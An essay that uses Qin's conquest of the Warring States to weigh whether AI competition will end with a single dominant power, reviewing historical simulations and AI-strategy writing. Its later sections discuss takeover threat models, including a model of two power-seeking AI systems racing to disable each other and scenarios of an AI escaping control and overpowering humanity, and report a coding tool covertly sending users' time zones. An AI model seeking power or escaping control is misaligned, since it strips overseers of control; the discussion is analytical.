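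In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) built this feedback into a simulation that runs from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Farming states conquer their neighbours until they outrun their supply lines or meet a strong rival. Each state's warrior class keeps growing, and when the land can no longer support it, the state splits in civil war. Cavalry appears on the western steppe in 1000 BC and takes about 500 years to spread east. States that face better fighters improve their own armies, and their neighbours then have to catch up.

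When Bennett removed the nomadic threat from his model, very large states did not form. He also tried letting armies improve slowly everywhere as population grew. This produced fairly large states of equal strength, and none could dominate the others. He concludes that the model needs a shock that strengthens some states before others.

However, the model partly assumes the importance of nomads. In its main version, all military improvement starts with them, and Bennett chose some key values to match known dates. Rivalry among China's own states was another source of improvement. Qin began Shang Yang's reforms after losing land to Wei, not after a nomadic invasion.

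Bennett's *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories* presents the model as a way to study Scheidel's question about Rome, but the model does poorly on that question. After AD 500 it produces a few very large states in Europe, as in East Asia, and Bennett acknowledges that something else must account for the many smaller European states that actually existed. The model may explain why large empires appeared in several parts of Eurasia, but not why they stopped appearing in Europe.

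The steppe is hard to credit with Qin's victory in 221 BC because the nomads seem to have united too late. In Bennett's simulation, separate tribes harass the Chinese states for several centuries, but a large confederation forms only around 200 BC. That roughly matches the rise of the Xiongnu, the nomadic power that confronted the Han.

The steppe posed some danger before Qin unified China in 221 BC. Ko and colleagues note that Qin, Zhao and Yan all bordered the steppe and built long walls, and Zhao created its cavalry in 307 BC. But walls can secure newly taken land as well as keep out raiders. The steppe may have helped to make the northern states strong, but it does not explain why Qin beat Zhao and Yan, which had the same kind of frontier. It better explains what happened after unification, when later dynasties faced much larger steppe confederations.

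### The ideal of a single ruler

By the fourth century BC the Warring States had their own armies, laws and border walls, and their customs and scripts were drifting apart. They might have become separate nations, as European states later did. Pines argues that educated men, who took work at any court that would employ them, prevented this. Shang Yang was a foreigner who served Qin, as was Li Si, who came from Chu.

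Men like these had little reason to be loyal to one state. They disagreed about most things, but broadly agreed that war would end only when one ruler governed "all under heaven". Pines finds no thinker of the period who defended a state's independence as a goal in itself. The threatened states therefore had no developed argument for remaining separate, even though they had armies to resist Qin.

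That silence is striking, but the surviving texts come largely from these same travelling scholars, and Qin later ordered the other states' chronicles destroyed. Ordinary people may have felt more attached to their states than the scholars did. Rebels against Qin quickly revived the names of the conquered kingdoms.

Hui believes that war unified China. She doubts that culture was decisive, since Europeans also had a common culture and an ideal of universal empire. The Church, Latin and the memory of Rome linked educated people across the continent, many of whom also worked for foreign rulers.

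The ideal of a unified China was older than the empire, but it did not stop the six kings from fighting for their thrones, and it gave no particular conqueror an advantage. It probably mattered more after 221 BC, when warlords who wanted to reunite China could appeal to an empire that had existed, while those who wanted permanent division had no respected tradition to cite.

### Evidence that would separate strategy from structure

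Geography and the steppe explain the return of unity better than they explain Qin's victory. Whether someone else would have unified China if Qin had failed is harder to say. Researchers could investigate this by adding reforms and alliances to the simulations. They could start in 356 BC with the major states in their real positions, then vary only how thoroughly each state reforms and how well its enemies cooperate. If one state nearly always ended up ruling the rest, geography would have made a conqueror likely, and strategy would only have determined which state it was. If several states survived for centuries when they cooperated well, that would strongly support Hui's view that the outcome was open.

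Archaeologists could help test the steppe explanation by dating the northern threat more precisely. If they found signs that nomads put heavy pressure on Qin before Shang Yang's reforms, and much less on Wei and Qi, the steppe would be a more plausible cause of those reforms. It would be a less plausible cause if the pressure came later or was just as heavy on Zhao and Yan.

China's later history is a rough test, because the country broke up and reunited several times on much the same land under rulers of very different ability. The north repeatedly won, which favours structural explanations over those based on individual rulers. But every later unifier could copy Qin's institutions and claim to be restoring an empire, so these cases are not independent of Qin's conquest in 221 BC. Regions with no earlier empire to imitate would make a cleaner comparison. One candidate is northern India before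 the Maurya empire, where a single conqueror also took over a group of rival kingdoms.

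## Does the case suggest that AI competition will end with one winner?

Few writers on AI seem to have used Qin's conquest as a precedent. The closest example about AI companies is a July 2026 post for investors, *The Warring States Period*. The post counts ten large-scale developers (five American, four Chinese, and Mistral in France). A year earlier, its author had expected returns to concentrate around OpenAI, Anthropic and a few established firms, but SpaceX and Meta then released competitive models within a few weeks. He now expects the lead to keep passing between companies unless one achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Money and talent would then gather around that company. The post doesn't mention Qin and uses the Warring States to represent rivalry without a lasting leader, although the real period ended when Qin conquered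 the other states.

Qin matters much more in *Welcome To The New Warring States*, an October 2025 essay in Noema magazine by the Shanghai scholar Huang. Huang writes that the United States and China are in effect accusing each other of being Qin, and that both may be right. He calls AI the modern "iron" and argues that a nation whose AI was a generation ahead might have the kind of advantage American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. It might not need to fight, because other states would come to depend on its systems, keeping their flags and parliaments but losing real sovereignty.

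Iron is a weak parallel, since Wei and Qi had much the same weapons as Qin and failed. Huang himself puts more weight on institutions and predicts that the most "adaptive" political system will win. The problem, as with Hui's two kinds of reform, is that the label is easy to apply once the winner is known.

Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus*, a history of information networks that runs up to AI, uses Qin as an example of a repressive empire, not of a contest with one winner. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026) collects historical parallels for thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong, but omits Qin. Its closest cases to Qin's are Bismarck's unification of Germany, the Manchu conquest of China and Napoleon. Many of its other takeovers resemble Cortés's conquest of Mexico, in which a small outside force overpowered a society that had never met anything like it,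 whereas Qin's enemies had known Qin for centuries.

Apart from Huang, the writers discussed below argue about a single AI winner without mentioning Qin, so the parallels with it are not theirs.

### The argument that a standoff cannot last

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The term means a lead large enough that its holder could choose to dominate all rivals.

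David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that someone will probably gain such a position within our lifetime. Otherwise, he argues, hostile powers would have to go on pointing missiles at one another forever while building ever more capable AI. Either nobody would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the others, or everyone who did would choose not to. Matolcsi doesn't rule this out, but he thinks a war or a treaty is likely to end the standoff. The powers could agree to let AI systems they all trust enforce the peace, so the result need not be a conquest.

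The argument for a single winner is that even a small yearly chance of one power taking over adds up over time. If a standoff has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending in rule by one power, the chance that it ends this way within 135 years is about 74 per cent. That is the time from the start of Shang Yang's reforms to Qin's final victory. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is only 13 per cent. Nobody knows the true yearly figure, and it could fall as the powers learn to live with one another. The argument also requires the winner to stay in power, but Qin's empire collapsed within fifteen years.

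*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* guesses that there is a 17 per cent chance that one nation comes to control the future, a 25 per cent chance that no nation gains a decisive advantage this century, and a 58 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. It puts the chance that the leading project tries for sole control at two in three, but expects three-quarters of those attempts to end in catastrophe. The figure for one winner is low partly because an AI that overpowered humanity and then ruled alone would count as a catastrophe, not as a unipolar outcome.

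### How large a lead would be enough?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate the lead a winner would need. He assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. In his judgment, a great power with a thirty-year technological lead could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace he assumed for AI, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years.

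A company could build that lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything others published. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage.

A leading AI project's rivals might unite against it. Kokotajlo replied that pooling AI research is harder than organising a trade embargo, because progress depends on rare, gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition is itself a project that could gain the decisive advantage. The Warring States period gives some support to the second point, since Qi broke Wei's dominance and then became the leading power.

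In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his earlier argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 90 more ideas than its nearest rival, and the rival gains 30 a year, the company is three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and can close the same gap in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to make secret discoveries ten times faster too, which is hard if most of the ideas it uses are public. He still thought that one project could win, but concluded that progress shared among many groups works strongly against it.

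In a 2023 draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used a simpler model. Two AI systems seek power. The first needs a time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second starts later, by a lag *L*, and needs a time *D* to prepare its defence. The first becomes the sole winner if

*A* < *L* + *D*

Nobody knows these times, so the model treats each as a bell curve. In one example, the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3, so the defender is ready at 18, on average 12 units before the attack. The standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1, which gives the gap a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The chance that the attack comes before the defender is ready is about 0.003, because the gap would have to be nearly three standard deviations below its average. If the attack instead takes 6 and the lag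 is 60, the defender is on average 57 units too late, and a single winner is almost certain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the second kind of case, partly because cyber conflict seems to favour the attacker when both sides invest little. Heavier investment may favour the defender, who can then find and repair most weak points. They also extend the model so that each system weighs the risks. Attacking is less attractive if failure would bring heavy retaliation, and a single winner is less likely if there are many contenders or none of them knows who is ahead.

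This model does not account for how Qin won. Qin was behind Wei in 356 BC and needed 135 years of reform, diplomacy and war to conquer its rivals. They had plenty of time to prepare a defence, but each army they lost or district they ceded made the next defence harder to organise. The model, however, assumes that the attacker cannot change the defender's preparation time. A contender that starts behind can still become the only power left if it keeps weakening the others.

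### Reasons to expect lasting rivalry

Europe, which stayed divided after Rome fell, is the main counterexample. People who expect one winner reply that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, and that only about seven cover the same territory today. But consolidation into seven states doesn't show that those seven will become one. China also had seven large states by the fourth century BC, and several strong contenders failed to unite them before Qin did.

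Nuclear weapons once seemed likely to force that step on the whole world. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell forecast that by 2000, unless something quite unforeseen occurred, there would be either a world government or a catastrophe on the scale of a global war. He expected Russia and the West to keep quarrelling until Russia had enough atomic bombs, and then to fight. By 2000 there had been neither a world government nor a catastrophe on that scale.

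One defence of Russell is that military technology stopped advancing fast enough to upset the balance. Nobody built a reliable shield against long-range missiles, so neither side could hope to win. On this view, AI will bring back the rapid progress he expected, which could end the peace. The opposing view is that deliberate choices, such as the treaty that limited missile defences, did more to keep the peace. If so, governments might be able to keep it by agreement again, though they would have to negotiate while the technology was changing much faster.

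The AI researcher Richard Ngo suspects that rule by one seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, most scenarios in which powerful AI arrives soon lean towards a central project or a single AI that escapes control. Ngo's suspicion is a good reason not to treat the number of such scenarios as evidence that one power will win, but it doesn't show that rivalry will last. Qin's victory may likewise look more inevitable now than it did in 247 BC, because much of the story of the conquest comes from Qin's own records.

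### Do gains compound, and do rivals notice?

Each province that Qin could tax and conscript gave it more money and soldiers for the next war. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that helps build its successor. The investor post points to some early signs of this, but its working assumption is that no company will achieve recursive self-improvement within the next few years.

Even if such feedback takes hold, it may do so at more than one company. When Qin took half of Chu, it strengthened itself and weakened a rival at the same time. A company that trains a better model does not make its competitors' models worse, and those competitors may be getting a similar boost from their own models.

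Positions have also changed quickly. According to *The Warring States Period*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of 2025, became competitive again with its Gemini models, and by July 2026 was again struggling to keep pace with the two companies' releases. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, doubt about who leads discourages attack. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated in funding and revenue, but Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have other businesses that can pay for repeated attempts to catch up.

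Public releases make it easier to spot a leader than it was in the fourth century BC, when Qi looked more dangerous than Qin. But companies choose which systems to share, and Kokotajlo expected the leading ones to "go quiet" as the stakes rose. Governments can also be slow to act on what they learn. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* recounts that foreign governments did not inspect the secret Soviet biological weapons programme until two years after a defector revealed it. Qin's rivals had time for a two-year delay, but governments today would not if a lead of 0.3 years can be decisive.

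### Can rivals copy the leader, or the leader absorb them?

Han and Wei would have had to rebuild their governments while losing land and soldiers. AI companies can catch up more easily, because researchers change jobs and a developer can train its model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. According to *The Warring States Period*, Anthropic worried enough about this that its coding tool secretly transmitted users' time zones to hinder Chinese labs. But stolen knowledge takes time to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the Americans, as Kokotajlo points out.

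Some AI companies do business with the leaders instead of uniting against them. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Alphabet for $920 million. These deals are a little like the peace that Zhao granted Qin in 279 BC, which left Qin free to attack Chu. They are better for SpaceX than the peace was for Zhao, because SpaceX can spend the rent on training its own models.

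Qin could also make its victories last, at least for a while, by turning defeated states into counties run by its own officials. A company can buy a failing competitor, but the researchers may leave. A country would find it much harder to absorb another country using AI alone. Huang suggests that it could instead build its systems into other states' ports, health services and government offices. He cites China's port-logistics platform LOGINK and the American firm Palantir's contract for health data in England. Both have already caused alarm, however, and the United States has banned LOGINK. Customers were also alarmed when Anthropic's Fable models went on sale, were banned and then returned. The investor post's author expects this to push buyers towards AI that nobody can cut off. People who notice their dependence early may put up the kind of resistance that Qin mostly avoided.

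### Nuclear weapons and governments

A nuclear power facing defeat could destroy its attacker's capital, which none of the states Qin conquered could do. A would-be winner would therefore have to disable that power's arsenal or persuade it to disarm. Matolcsi thinks AI well short of the most powerful imaginable could probably disable an arsenal, for example by using bee-sized drones to fly in and cut the weapons' wires. This is speculation, and the attacker would have to be confident of finding nearly every weapon, including those on submarines.

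Deterrence could also break down before anyone had such a capability. If intelligence officials told their government that a rival was three months from being able to disable its weapons, the government might strike first. Nuclear threats are also less believable as a response to small losses than to an attack on a country's survival, and Qin took most of its territory piece by piece. A modern state that gained ground through trade, cyberattacks and technical dependence might never give its rivals a clear moment to resist.

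The biggest difference between AI companies and the Warring States is that the companies are subject to governments. A modern government can tax a company, break it up or take it over, whereas the Zhou king had only ritual rank by the Warring States period. According to the investor post, OpenAI has proposed giving the American government 5 per cent of its equity. The government already holds 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Huang concludes that the real competition is now between states.

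Governments may also be better placed than companies to build a decisive lead. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had used, objected that a company that refuses to sell its best technology will earn less and fall behind in computing power. Kokotajlo answered that a government could pay for a secret project by taxing the whole economy. Some people therefore expect the West to merge its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* denies that such a merger is inevitable and tentatively concludes that it would do more harm than good by concentrating power.

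A government could also lose authority over its companies. The political scientist Ian Bremmer fears that a "techno-elite" with powerful AI could displace elected government, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). There is a precedent in ancient China, where three clans grew more powerful than the ruler of Jin and divided the state among themselves.
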